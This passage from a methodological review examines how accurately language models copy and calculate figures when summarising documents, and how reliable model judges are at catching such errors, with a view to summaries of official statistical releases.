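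Zhang, Feng and Zhou also calculated how high a judge's error rate could be before their test stopped working. The strictest limit for any collection was 17.5%. They write that the judges' confidence intervals for that collection lie entirely below the limit, but the table in their appendix gives upper ends of 22% to 26%. The two collections with uniform results also have problems. In HaluEval, the "faithful" summaries are the references that came with news articles and the others are hallucinated counterparts, so the labels are little evidence of how annotators read. In AggreFact-Other, more than half of the sampled sentences were fragments that the annotator could not label.

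Their manual review is more convincing. It covered 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled "faithful", and 61 of them were unfaithful. Such summaries range from 2% of the "faithful" ones in one collection to 40% in another. The team found the same problem in labels for single sentences. One summary stated that sales-tax collection had increased by 40%, but according to the source, it stood at 40%, compared with 32% a year earlier. The sentence had been labelled faithful, perhaps because a hurried annotator saw "40%" in both texts.

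For statistical releases, having annotators mark every figure seems safer than asking them for an overall verdict. Agreement with whole-summary labels is also a poor way to choose a model judge, since a lenient judge can agree with those labels most often.

### Telling a judge what counts

What a model judge counts as an error depends on its prompt. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, wrote one for summaries of financial texts, with ten error categories. The examples below apply the categories to the invented release:

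| Category | Example of a faulty summary |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | "The employment rate was 4.2%." |
| Numerical error | "The unemployment rate was 4.4%." |
| Negation flip | "Response to the survey was not low." |
| Temporal confusion | "The rate was 4.2% in March to May." |
| Causal fabrication | "High interest rates pushed unemployment to 4.2%." |
| Unsupported inference | "The figures point to a weakening labour market." |
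| Detail fabrication | "The office interviewed 40,000 households." |
| Merging claims | "The office revised the rate from 4.1% to 4.2%." |
| Omission of qualifiers | "Unemployment rose by 0.2 points." |
| Over-generalisation | "Unemployment has been 4.2% all year." |

The judge, GPT-4.1, receives the source text, a list of its key facts and the summary. It returns a yes-or-no verdict, each faulty claim with its type and an explanation, and one severity grade from "none" to "high". The prompt does not define the grades, so two judges could easily use them differently.

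This prompt suits official statistics better than most because it has a category for omitted qualifiers. The category's definition, "Drops hedging, making tentative claims definitive", clearly covers a "may" that becomes a "will", but less clearly covers a missing ±0.3. The prompt's definition of a hallucination doesn't cover the missing interval either, because it applies only to claims that the source contradicts or fails to support, and a missing interval is not a claim. A version for statistical releases should name intervals, revisions and response warnings. The list of key facts is also a weakness, because the model that invented each test text wrote the list too, and the judge may overlook a caveat that the list leaves out.

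Pawar and colleagues used this judge to label test data for detectors that work without the source. Some of these detectors have a model answer the same prompt ten times and look for disagreement in meaning. This mostly failed on the financial summaries. In 99% of the cases with a hallucination, all ten answers fell into one group, so the standard measure of disagreement was zero. The grouping relies on the similarity of embeddings, which barely changes when a figure does, so it may have missed real disagreement about numbers. Either way, comparing the summary with its source seems the better check when the source is available.

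### The errors that judges miss

Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, tested judges on one error type at a time. They had a Llama model summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two annotators checked each summary for ten types of error, and the researchers settled disagreements. At least one hallucination turned up in 70.3% of the summaries, which averaged between four and five sentences. Four model judges then looked for the same errors. The table shows their balanced accuracy on whole summaries, in percent, for six of the types:

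| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the conversation missing | 82.9 | 60.3 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| Added explanation | 72.9 | 73.2 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| Wrong speaker | 70.8 | 72.9 | 69.7 | 58.7 |
| Details linked wrongly | 68.8 | 54.1 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Added conversation | 62.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 50.0 |
| Changed meaning | 55.0 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 47.8 |

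Guessing would score 50, so none of the judges could reliably detect a changed meaning. This category includes exaggeration and replaced words, such as "tofu" for "mushroom", and would also include a replaced digit. Only GPT-5 was clearly better than chance at finding wrongly linked details, an error similar to giving last quarter's rate for this quarter's. The errors most like those in statistical summaries are therefore among the ones these judges were worst at detecting.

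Ramnath and colleagues suggest that the judges tolerate changes in meaning that the annotators, working to a fairly strict standard, marked as errors. If that is right, the scores partly reflect a disagreement about standards, which is less likely over a wrong unemployment rate. Newer models may also do better. But a longer list of error types in the prompt is unlikely to be enough. When the prompt contained the full taxonomy instead of a basic definition of hallucination, GPT-5's overall score rose from 66.1 to 67.2 and Claude's from 65.4 to 68.4, while Llama's fell from 64.4 to 61.0. Differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance with 192 summaries.

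The position of errors matters to evaluators who check only part of each summary. Invented additions were mostly at the end, and changed meanings were mostly in the middle. Checking only the opening sentence, which usually contains the headline figure, would miss many errors of both kinds.

### False alarms on correct figures

A judge that flags everything finds every error, so a test of judges has to include material without errors. Panda (2026), in *FINVERBENCH*, built such a test from the annual financial statements of 43 large US companies, using one clean set per company and altered sets in which one number was off by 0.5% to 20%. In the main comparison, models had to decide whether each of the 43 clean sets and 62 altered sets was consistent.

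Twelve of the fourteen complete model runs found at least 87% of the planted errors. But nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, also reported errors in 95% to 100% of the clean statements. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors without a false alarm. With 43 sets, though, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 8.2%, by a formula slightly more cautious than 3/n.

Most of the false alarms that Panda examined came from misunderstanding a real discrepancy rather than from bad arithmetic. This was true of 39 of GPT-4.1's 41. For example, the model added up the cash, receivables and inventory in Cisco's statement, got $18.2 billion, and reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The statement didn't list the other assets that made up the difference. The prompt encouraged this mistake because it included simplified sums to check, so the false-alarm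 rates may not hold for other prompts.

A judge of statistical summaries could make a similar mistake. The ONS's employment, unemployment and inactivity rates add up to 101%, which looks like an error to anyone who assumes they have the same denominator. But the judge's task is easier, because it only has to compare the summary with the release, whereas Panda's models had to infer from the statements alone whether a number was wrong.

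The planted errors were also too easy to find. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. After Panda rounded the altered numbers, the share that Claude Sonnet 4 found fell from 100% to 79.0%. Anyone who plants errors in summaries of official statistics should give them the same number of decimals as the real figures, such as 4.4% rather than 4.41% for a rate.

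### Correcting the count

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct its count. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of correct figures that it passes. If the true error rate is r, the judge flags this share of all figures:

f = r × Se + (1 − r) × (1 − Sp)

The first part is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for r gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges:

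r = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 5% of the figures. The true error rate is then about (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 2.6%. Of 10,000 figures, about 260 are wrong, and the judge catches 208 of them. It also flags 3% of the 9,740 correct figures, or 292, so more than half of its 500 flags are false alarms.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from a sample that people have checked by hand. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. With their formula rewritten for errors, the variance of r is approximately:

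[f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of figures that the judge checked, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct figures in the hand-checked sample. Suppose the judge in the example checked 2,000 figures, and people checked 100 wrong and 100 correct ones. The margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points, so the true rate could be from zero to 7%. With 1,000 correct figures in the sample, the margin falls to about 1.8 points. When errors are rare, most of the hand-checked figures should be correct ones, because the estimate depends mainly on the false-alarm rate.

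*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, where GPT-5.4 judged whether the two comments were similar. On 164 hand-labelled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, close to the values in the example. But the specificity estimate comes from three false alarms in 94 pairs, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The study calculated its confidence intervals by resampling whole papers instead of single pairs, which allows for clustering. An evaluator of statistical summaries could resample whole releases in the same way.

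With too few hand-checked items, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, and three of its four corrected rates for one catalogue were below zero. The specificity for that catalogue was estimated from only three labels. The same study shows that a judge's overall rate can be nearly right even when its verdicts on single items are unreliable. Its judge made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled out and shifted the rate by only 4 percentage points. The people who checked the judge could see its verdicts on their form, which may have made them agree with it more often.

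The 3/n rule assumes that the checker never misses an error. If the checker catches only a share Se of errors (its sensitivity), the limit becomes 3/(n × Se). For a judge that catches one error in five, zero flags in 300 figures is therefore compatible with a true error rate of up to 5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a sensitivity about that low for a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions. It estimated sensitivity for recurring patterns of error, not single turns of conversation, so it presents its corrected rates only as illustrations. A judge's sensitivity per summary is likewise unsuitable for correcting an error rate per figure.

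A judge's sensitivity and specificity also depend on which model's output it is judging. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with exam questions. It measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. When Fiedler used the same sensitivity and specificity for both models, a corrected comparison put the worse model ahead with apparent confidence. An office would therefore need to hand-check a sample of each model's summaries before comparing the two.

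## Experiments on copied and invented figures

The most direct way to find out how often a model gets figures wrong is to have it summarise a document and check the summary against the original. Researchers have done this with medical consultations, drug trials, research papers and company filings, but apparently not yet with statistical releases. Most counted unsupported statements of every kind, so their rates are only a rough guide to errors in figures.

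### Unsupported sentences in clinical notes

The lowest published rate for medical summaries, 1.47%, comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4 write doctors' notes from the transcripts of the same 25 primary-care consultations in 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the transcript did not support. The doctors classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

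The study sorts the 191 sentences into 82 fabrications, 56 false negations, 33 errors of context and 20 invented causes. It has no separate category for wrong numbers, so the results don't show how often GPT-4 miscopied a dose or a blood pressure.

The doctors also found 1,712 relevant transcript sentences whose content was missing from the notes, nine for every hallucinated sentence. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. The omission rate that Asgari and colleagues report, 3.45%, is only a little over twice the hallucination rate because it is a share of the transcript's sentences, and a transcript is much longer than a note.

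The 1.47% is also an average over 18 very different experiments in a process of trial and error, so it does not describe any one system well. In one experiment, GPT-4 first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list. This produced 54 hallucinated sentences in 25 notes, compared with 9 under a structured prompt that asked for the note directly. More than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study came from that experiment. The 18 also appear to include one experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves and one that started from a deliberately bad note.

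The failure of the two-step method matters to statistical offices because listing the figures in a release and then writing from the list seems safe. The method may still be safe for releases, since a table of rates is easier to list than a conversation, but an office would have to test it.

Smaller changes to the prompt helped. Asgari and colleagues compared the structured prompt with a later version that told GPT-4 to preserve quantities and to write "unknown" where the transcript had no information. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, but that could easily be due to chance, since five tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 38% of the time.

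### Imprecise numbers and added claims in trial summaries

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, looked at numbers separately. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each received the records of 200 clinical trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They summarised every record three times, for healthcare providers, patients and payers such as insurers, which made 1,800 summaries. The prompt told the models to use only the record and to acknowledge missing data. A single annotator then marked 51 of the outputs on six dimensions, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness:

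| Dimension | What a good mark requires | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | Nothing that goes beyond the trial's data | 1.55 |
| Factual accuracy | Correct effect sizes, percentages and other numerical results | 2.29 |
| Selective reporting | Balance between favourable and unfavourable results | 2.71 |
| Statistical integrity | Correct statements about significance and confidence intervals | 2.73 |
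| Outcome coverage | All primary outcomes, with no important gaps | above 2.29 |
| Risk and safety | Adverse events reported accurately and in proportion | above 2.29 |

The paper gives four of the means in its text and shows the other two only in a chart. Those two must be above 2.29, because factual accuracy had the second-lowest mean.

A mean score puts limits on the error rate but doesn't give its exact value. With only three possible marks, a mean of 1.55 for unsupported claims means that between 45% and 73% of the outputs got the lowest mark. For factual accuracy, between 35% and 71% fell short of full marks, and anywhere from zero to 35% could have had a clear numerical error. These limits apply to the 51 marked outputs, and a second annotator might have marked them differently.

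So at least a third of the marked summaries had some problem with their numbers, although the models were given the results. Unsupported claims were worse still, and the task may have encouraged them. The record had seven fields, such as the trial's phase, treatments and results, but none specifically for adverse events, doses or the criteria for admitting patients, which a summary for doctors normally covers. A model that follows the usual form has to leave gaps or fill them with information from outside the record.

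Statistical releases have similar gaps. They often give no reason for a change, so a model prompted for "the main drivers" may add one of its own.

Williams also scored all 1,800 summaries with an entailment metric. Its correlation with the annotator's marks for unsupported claims was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero. Williams's explanation is that a plausible addition can get a normal score because it does not contradict the record. But entailment models have a separate "neutral" category for statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. A more likely reason is that the metric compared each sentence with the whole record at once, the method that Laban and colleagues had found to fail. The average entailment probability was only 0.16 to 0.25 depending on the model, so the metric gave most sentences low scores, whether or not the record supported them.

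Williams's main positive result is that adding ten abstracts from related medical papers to each prompt raised the average entailment probability by 0.0125. The rise is statistically significant because Williams compared 1,800 pairs of summaries, but it is tiny, and the score doesn't track the most common problem. With official statistics, extra documents would also bring in figures for other periods and older vintages, which could make errors more likely.

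### No errors in 75 answers

Some results are much better. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) gave four models 24 research papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice causes breast cancer in humans. The models and a panel of experts filled in the same questionnaire about each paper. The researchers compared 75 of each model's written answers with the combined answers of three experts, then checked any claims the experts had not mentioned against the paper.

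GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no hallucinations or distortions in these answers. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had two and GPT-5 Nano had seven, some of them repeats of the same mistake. Several involved numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash left some tissue samples out of a total, and GPT-5 Nano misread a two-by-two table.

By the 3/n rule, zero errors in 75 answers is compatible with a true error rate of up to 4%, or about 12% if errors cluster by paper. The questions mostly asked about a paper's relevance, methods and limitations, so many could be answered without figures. The result is good evidence that these two models rarely invented facts about a paper they were given, but weaker evidence about how accurately they copy numbers.

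Both models made errors elsewhere in the questionnaire. When asked to find contradictions within a paper, GPT-5 invented or misread two and Gemini 2.5 Pro one. Gemini reported that the values for a subgroup did not add up to the right total, then wrote out the sum, which was correct.

Document length also seemed to matter. The human evaluator had found 13 contradictions in the papers. No model found more than one of them when given the full text. When given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The researchers attribute this to the limits of the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), but they had chosen models whose windows could hold a whole paper. Difficulty attending to detail across a long text seems a better explanation. Every passage in the second test contained a contradiction, so the test doesn't show how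 often the models would raise false alarms on sound passages.

### Figures from the training data

An early suspicion was that models invent figures, even with the source available, because they represent numbers badly. *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (White, 2022) tested eight summarisers, including versions of BART, T5 and Pegasus. In these systems, an encoder turns the source into vectors, and a decoder writes the summary from them. White froze the encoders and trained a small network to recover a number, such as 10.3%, from the vectors. If even a network trained for the purpose can't recover the number, the decoder probably can't copy it reliably.

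For percentages between 0 and 99.9, the typical error was 4.6 with the best encoder and 11.7 with the worst. Replacing the encoder's output with random vectors gave an error of 9.4, so some encoders did worse than random. White did not check whether the encoders with larger errors also led to more invented figures. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since today's chatbots mostly have no separate encoder.

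In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found a different cause. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, by training it further on examples of a particular kind of task. One version was trained on 1,000 examples of financial language tasks, such as writing summaries in the style of a company report. Another was trained on those examples plus 500 financial questions with answers and 2,000 calculation exercises.

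Each version summarised 240 short texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 came from the annual reports of US companies. Half of the texts contained amounts, such as sums of money, and half did not. A program flagged every summary with a currency amount that it couldn't match to the source. The table gives the share of summaries that it flagged:

| Training added to the base model | All texts | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts |
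|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Financial language (1,000 examples) | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Language, questions and calculations (3,500 examples) | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the last version, but its tables count 218 summaries out of 240, which is 90.8%.

The base model's 5.4% is also misleading because the model hardly ever invented a currency amount. The detailed count lists 15 flagged summaries out of 240, which would be 6.3%. In 14 of them the amount was in the source, and the other was borderline. The program failed to recognise the 14 copied amounts because the model had written them in forms like "$5 million".

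The high rates for the other two versions are more trustworthy. Two annotators checked 200 outputs by hand. Where they agreed, the program missed only 1 of 88 outputs with invented currency amounts and wrongly flagged 7 of 54 clean ones. Six of those seven came from the base model.

Li and Liu also tested whether the calculation exercises had made the model invent figures more often. The version with the exercises had more training examples as well as different ones, so they trained a control version on 3,500 examples of financial language alone. The control invented currency amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, compared with 90.8% for the version with the exercises. Its rate was also lower than that of the version with 1,000 examples, so more training of the same kind doesn't explain the higher figure. Li and Liu conclude that the questions and calculations added 26.2 percentage points.

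That estimate is probably too high. On the synthetic texts, the control version tended to repeat one sentence until it ran out of space, which left it few chances to invent anything. Li and Liu accept that this lowered the control rate of 64.6%, but write that it doesn't affect the 26.2-point difference. However, a control rate that is too low makes the difference too large. On the excerpts from real annual reports, the effect goes the other way. The version trained only on 1,000 language examples invented amounts in 72 of 80 summaries, and the version with calculation exercises did so in 62. The exercises clearly didn't stop the model from inventing amounts, but it's uncertain whether they made it do so more often.

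Most of the invented amounts were the same few figures, repeated regardless of the source text. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the version trained on financial language, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those by the version trained with calculation exercises. Neither appeared in any of the base model's summaries. One source text reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%, but gave no amounts of money. The base model repeated the 142%. The version trained on financial language gave revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of $1,038 million. The version trained with calculation exercises put the growth in data-centre revenue at 14%.

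Li and Liu call this template injection. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow, and they supplied memorised values for all three. Li and Liu did not trace the values to particular training examples. The examples were synthetic and probably repetitive, which makes them easier to memorise, and larger models might behave differently.

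A statistical office could have the same problem if it trained a small model on its own past releases, because labour market bulletins repeat the same sentences every month with new rates. A memorised 4.1% would look normal in a summary of the invented release. One simple test is to give the model a release with the figures removed and see whether it writes any.

Fine-tuned models can also mix up details that are in the source. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested models on reports about the removal of blood clots from arteries in the brain. It reports hallucination rates of 23–25% across four models. About three quarters of the hallucinations concerned which side of the brain the vessel was on or which vessel doctors had reopened. Some were wrong figures, such as the time until blood flow returned. The study suggests that the models confused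 sides and vessels because the reports mention them so often.

### Leaderboards

Leaderboards cover far more models and documents than these experiments, but they use programs to check the summaries. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, relaunched its leaderboard in November 2025 with about 7,700 articles on ten subjects, including finance, medicine and law. Some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens. The prompt asks for a summary based only on the article, without inference. The company's detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5, leaving out articles that the model declined to summarise.

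In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. With so many articles, chance accounts for less than one percentage point either way in each rate, so it does not explain the gap between Flash-Lite and the others in the detector's results. All of these models now have successors.

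It is less clear that the larger models made more real errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara itself, acknowledges that automatic detectors and model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, nearly all of the leading model's 3.3% could be false alarms. Stronger models may also make more inferences that are correct but that the article doesn't state. The prompt forbids these, so the detector may be right to flag them, but they would hardly bother a reader.

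Vectara's comparisons within each model are easier to trust because they depend less on the model's style. Hallucination rates were higher for technically complex articles than for simple ones, and generally rose with length. Both findings suggest that long statistical bulletins are harder to summarise faithfully.

The other well-known leaderboard is FACTS Grounding, which Google DeepMind (2024) launched with 1,719 tasks to be answered from a supplied document. The best score at launch was 83.6%. Cheng and colleagues published lower supplied-document scores a year later, but these are hard to compare with the launch scores because they come from a different edition of the benchmark. Neither leaderboard's overall score separates wrong figures from other unsupported content, and Vectara's ten subjects do not include official statistics.

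### Why the rates differ so much

The rates are easier to compare when each is the share of outputs with at least one error. Some of the studies report this share directly. For the clinical notes, which averaged 29 sentences, it has to be estimated from the error rate per sentence, assuming that errors are independent.

| Study | Output | Error | Share of outputs with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
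| Asgari and colleagues | Clinical notes, mostly by GPT-4 | Any unsupported content | about 35% |
| Williams | Trial summaries by three models | Clearly unsupported claim | 45–73% |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* | Answers by GPT-5 | Hallucination or distortion | 0% |
| *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts* | Answers by GPT-5 Nano | Hallucination or distortion | 9% |
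| Li and Liu | Financial summaries by the base model | Invented currency amount | at most 0.4% |
| Li and Liu | The same after training on financial language | Invented currency amount | 82.5% |
| Vectara | Article summaries by Gemini 3 Pro | Score below 0.5 | 13.6% |

On this basis, the study with the lowest published rate for medical summaries has one of the higher rates.

Part of the remaining variation comes from how the studies define an error. Williams's annotator counted any claim that went beyond the data, including a plausible remark about how a drug works. Li and Liu's headline rates cover only currency amounts, so the base model's near-zero rate doesn't rule out other mistakes. The outputs also differ in length.

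Model size explains only some of the differences in results. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 Nano on the same papers, but a small model came first on Vectara's leaderboard, and Mistral 7B was very reliable until Li and Liu trained it further. That training had by far the largest effect in any of these experiments, and the model was tested on the same texts before and after.

The version trained on 1,000 financial examples invented amounts in 96.7% of summaries when the source text had none, and in 69.2% when it had some. The base model did not invent more amounts when the source had none, so the absence of an expected figure is a problem mainly for models with a strong tendency to supply one. A prompt or template that requires a figure might produce the same tendency in a better model, but none of these studies tested that.

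Results may not even carry over within one field. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation found only two that had tested a system on data from institutions not involved in developing it. A recent general-purpose model will probably copy a headline figure correctly from a short statistical release in most cases. The risk of error is higher with long bulletins that contain many similar rates, and with small models that an office has trained on its own texts.

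None of these studies reports separately how often a model copied a correct number but attached it to the wrong period or population. Li and Liu's program would probably miss this error, because it checks only whether an amount occurs in the source, not what it refers to. The doctors in Asgari and colleagues' study would have caught it, but the study's categories don't separate it from other errors. The mix-ups of sides and vessels in the blood-clot reports suggest such errors could be common in a bulletin with dozens of similar rates.

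## Experiments on changes, trends and calculated figures

A summary of a statistical release often contains numbers that don't appear in the release. The tables give levels, such as a rate for each region and quarter, but most readers want to know what went up, by how much, and which region has the highest rate. To tell them, the summariser has to work out a difference, a growth rate, a share, an average or a ranking. Words like "rose" and "steady" also express a comparison, even without a number. To check any of these claims, an evaluator has to repeat the calculation rather than search the release for the figure.

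### From two rates to a sentence

The invented release prints its quarterly change, so a model can simply copy it. Without that line, the model would have to get five steps right:

| Step | Correct result | Possible mistake | What the summary would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find both values | 4.2% and 4.0% | Reading the margin of 0.3 as the change | A rise of 0.3 points |
| Match period, vintage and unit | 4.0% is the revised rate for the previous quarter | Using the old 4.1% | A rise of 0.1 points |
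| Calculate | 0.2 points, or 5% of 4.0 | Dividing by 4.2 instead of 4.0 | A rate 4.8% higher |
| Keep the sign | Plus 0.2 | Subtracting the new rate from the old one | A fall of 0.2 points |
| Choose the verb | "Little changed", since the margin is about 0.4 | Treating any positive difference as a rise | "Unemployment rose" |

If a model got each of the five steps right 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, the whole sentence would be right 86% of the time. To average regional rates, a model also has to weight each region by the size of its workforce, and to call a rate "the highest rate in the country", it has to check every region. Most experiments cover only some of the five steps, and none of those below includes a margin of error.

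### Hidden numbers in company reports

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested the first three steps on the annual reports of large US companies. They hid one number at a time in the section where managers discuss the year's results, and a model had to restore it from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. If the sentence was about an increase in revenue, for example, the model might have to find the revenue for two years and subtract. An increase can be given in dollars or as a percentage, so the prompt also included a hint about the kind of number wanted.

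The hidden numbers fall into four types. A lookup needs one table cell, and a comparison needs one measure in two periods or categories. The other two types are calculations from two different measures, such as a profit margin, and calculations with three or more measures or several operations. In the smaller of two test sets, financial experts picked out 300 numbers that a reader could restore, from nine companies, and assigned the types themselves. The table shows the percentage that five of the sixteen models restored correctly:

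| Model | Lookup (212) | Comparison (58) | Two measures (22) | Three or more (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 81.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.7 | 34.5 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0 | 36.2 | 31.8 | 0.0 |

The three commercial models scored 3 to 6 points lower on comparisons than on lookups, and the two open models scored 30 to 46 points lower. The last column is based on eight numbers, so 37.5% means three correct answers.

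Panda cites this work as showing a fall from 95.6% on lookups to near zero on the most complex calculations, but that runs together different models. The 95.6% is Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy on the larger test set, which has 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. On that set it restored 97.0% of the lookups and eight of the ten most complex numbers. The scores near zero belong to smaller or open models. (The paper also gives Claude 82.6% on comparisons in this set, which must be a misprint if its other figures are right, since they imply about 96%.)

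In the larger set, comparisons were hardly more difficult than lookups. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94.0% of the comparisons and 91.8% of the lookups right, and even Qwen3 32B did slightly better on comparisons. This may be because Zhang and colleagues kept a number only if three leading models all judged that the report contained enough information to restore it. They accept that this may have removed the hardest cases. The other set is therefore better evidence that models are less accurate when they have to calculate, although it is small.

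Many of the errors were not arithmetic errors. Llama 3.3 70B often wrote something like "$150" for "$150 million", and correcting this mistake alone would have raised its accuracy on the larger set from 37.0% to 57.7%. Models could make the same error with statistical tables that count people in thousands. The scoring suits official figures because it rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one, so an answer of 4.4 would be marked wrong if the correct figure were 4.2.

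The sentence around the hidden number already gives the years and usually the word "increased" or "decreased". The model doesn't have to make those choices, so the results provide little evidence about the last two steps.

### Lost minus signs and long sums

*FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested arithmetic separately. Models received up to 100 financial calculations of eight types and were asked to reply with only the number, so they could not write out their working. Mistral 7B, an old and small model, got 29% right. Ministral 3 8B, a newer model of about the same size, got 72%. GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to minimal, solved 49 of the 50 problems it received. Its one error was an average over three quarters, which it gave as 24.71 instead of 24.05. With only 50 problems, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

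Mistral 7B was worst at the calculations that summaries need most. It got 58% of the simple differences right, but none of the percentage changes from the previous quarter or year. In one case it turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%. Whenever Ministral got a change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, so that −11.30 became 11.30. In a summary, that could turn a fall in unemployment into an equally large rise, and a checker that compares only the digits would miss the error. But the models had to reply with only a number, so it's unclear whether Ministral mistook the direction or would have written "fell by 11.30" in a sentence.

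The test counts an answer as correct if it is within 0.1 or 1% of the true value, so 0.3 would pass for a quarterly change of 0.2 percentage points. GPT-5's score suggests that its arithmetic is good in general, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy on changes of 0.1 or 0.2 points, which are the usual size in labour market releases.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) describes a much harder arithmetic test, in which models added two numbers of equal length, with 100 sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Without the ability to run code, every model became clearly less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors.

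Most of the mistakes were misalignments or carrying errors. In a misalignment, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by one or more digits. In a carrying error, it carries a one when a column adds up to only 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. A model that carries wrongly in 10 + 19 begins its answer with a 3. Together, these two kinds of error explain 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. How a model splits up numbers seems to matter too. GPT-5's tokeniser splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and the model did better when the length was a multiple of three.

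The error rates don't carry over to labour market bulletins, which contain no 20-digit numbers. Their rates have two or three digits, and their national counts of people seldom have more than nine or ten. The practical finding is that Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution came close to full accuracy at all lengths, usually by writing a short program to do the sum. It still failed when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the tool's answer.

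### Averages, peaks and trend words

In free text, a model also decides which figures to calculate. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) gave models the figures and a line chart for series such as border crossings, retail sales and population, and asked them to describe each series. A program then checked every average, maximum and minimum they stated, with a tolerance of 5%. GPT-4o got 99.8% of maxima right but only 92.1% of averages, and Claude 3 Haiku got 98.3% and 84.2%. A model can copy the maximum from the data but has to calculate the average. QwenVL, a small open model, got about half of its averages wrong.

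The same study includes a multiple-choice test in which models match a value to its date. Several models did poorly even on series of six numbers. GPT-5.1 got 46.7% right from the figures alone. These results exaggerate the problem for statistical tables, because the models saw only the starting date and had to count forward, and because the researchers had removed every question that another model could answer.

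Trend words were mostly right when the model had the figures. Zhou and colleagues checked captions by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had also received the average, maximum and minimum. The captions were correct in 98.0% of 467 claims that something went up and 99.7% of 328 claims that something went down.

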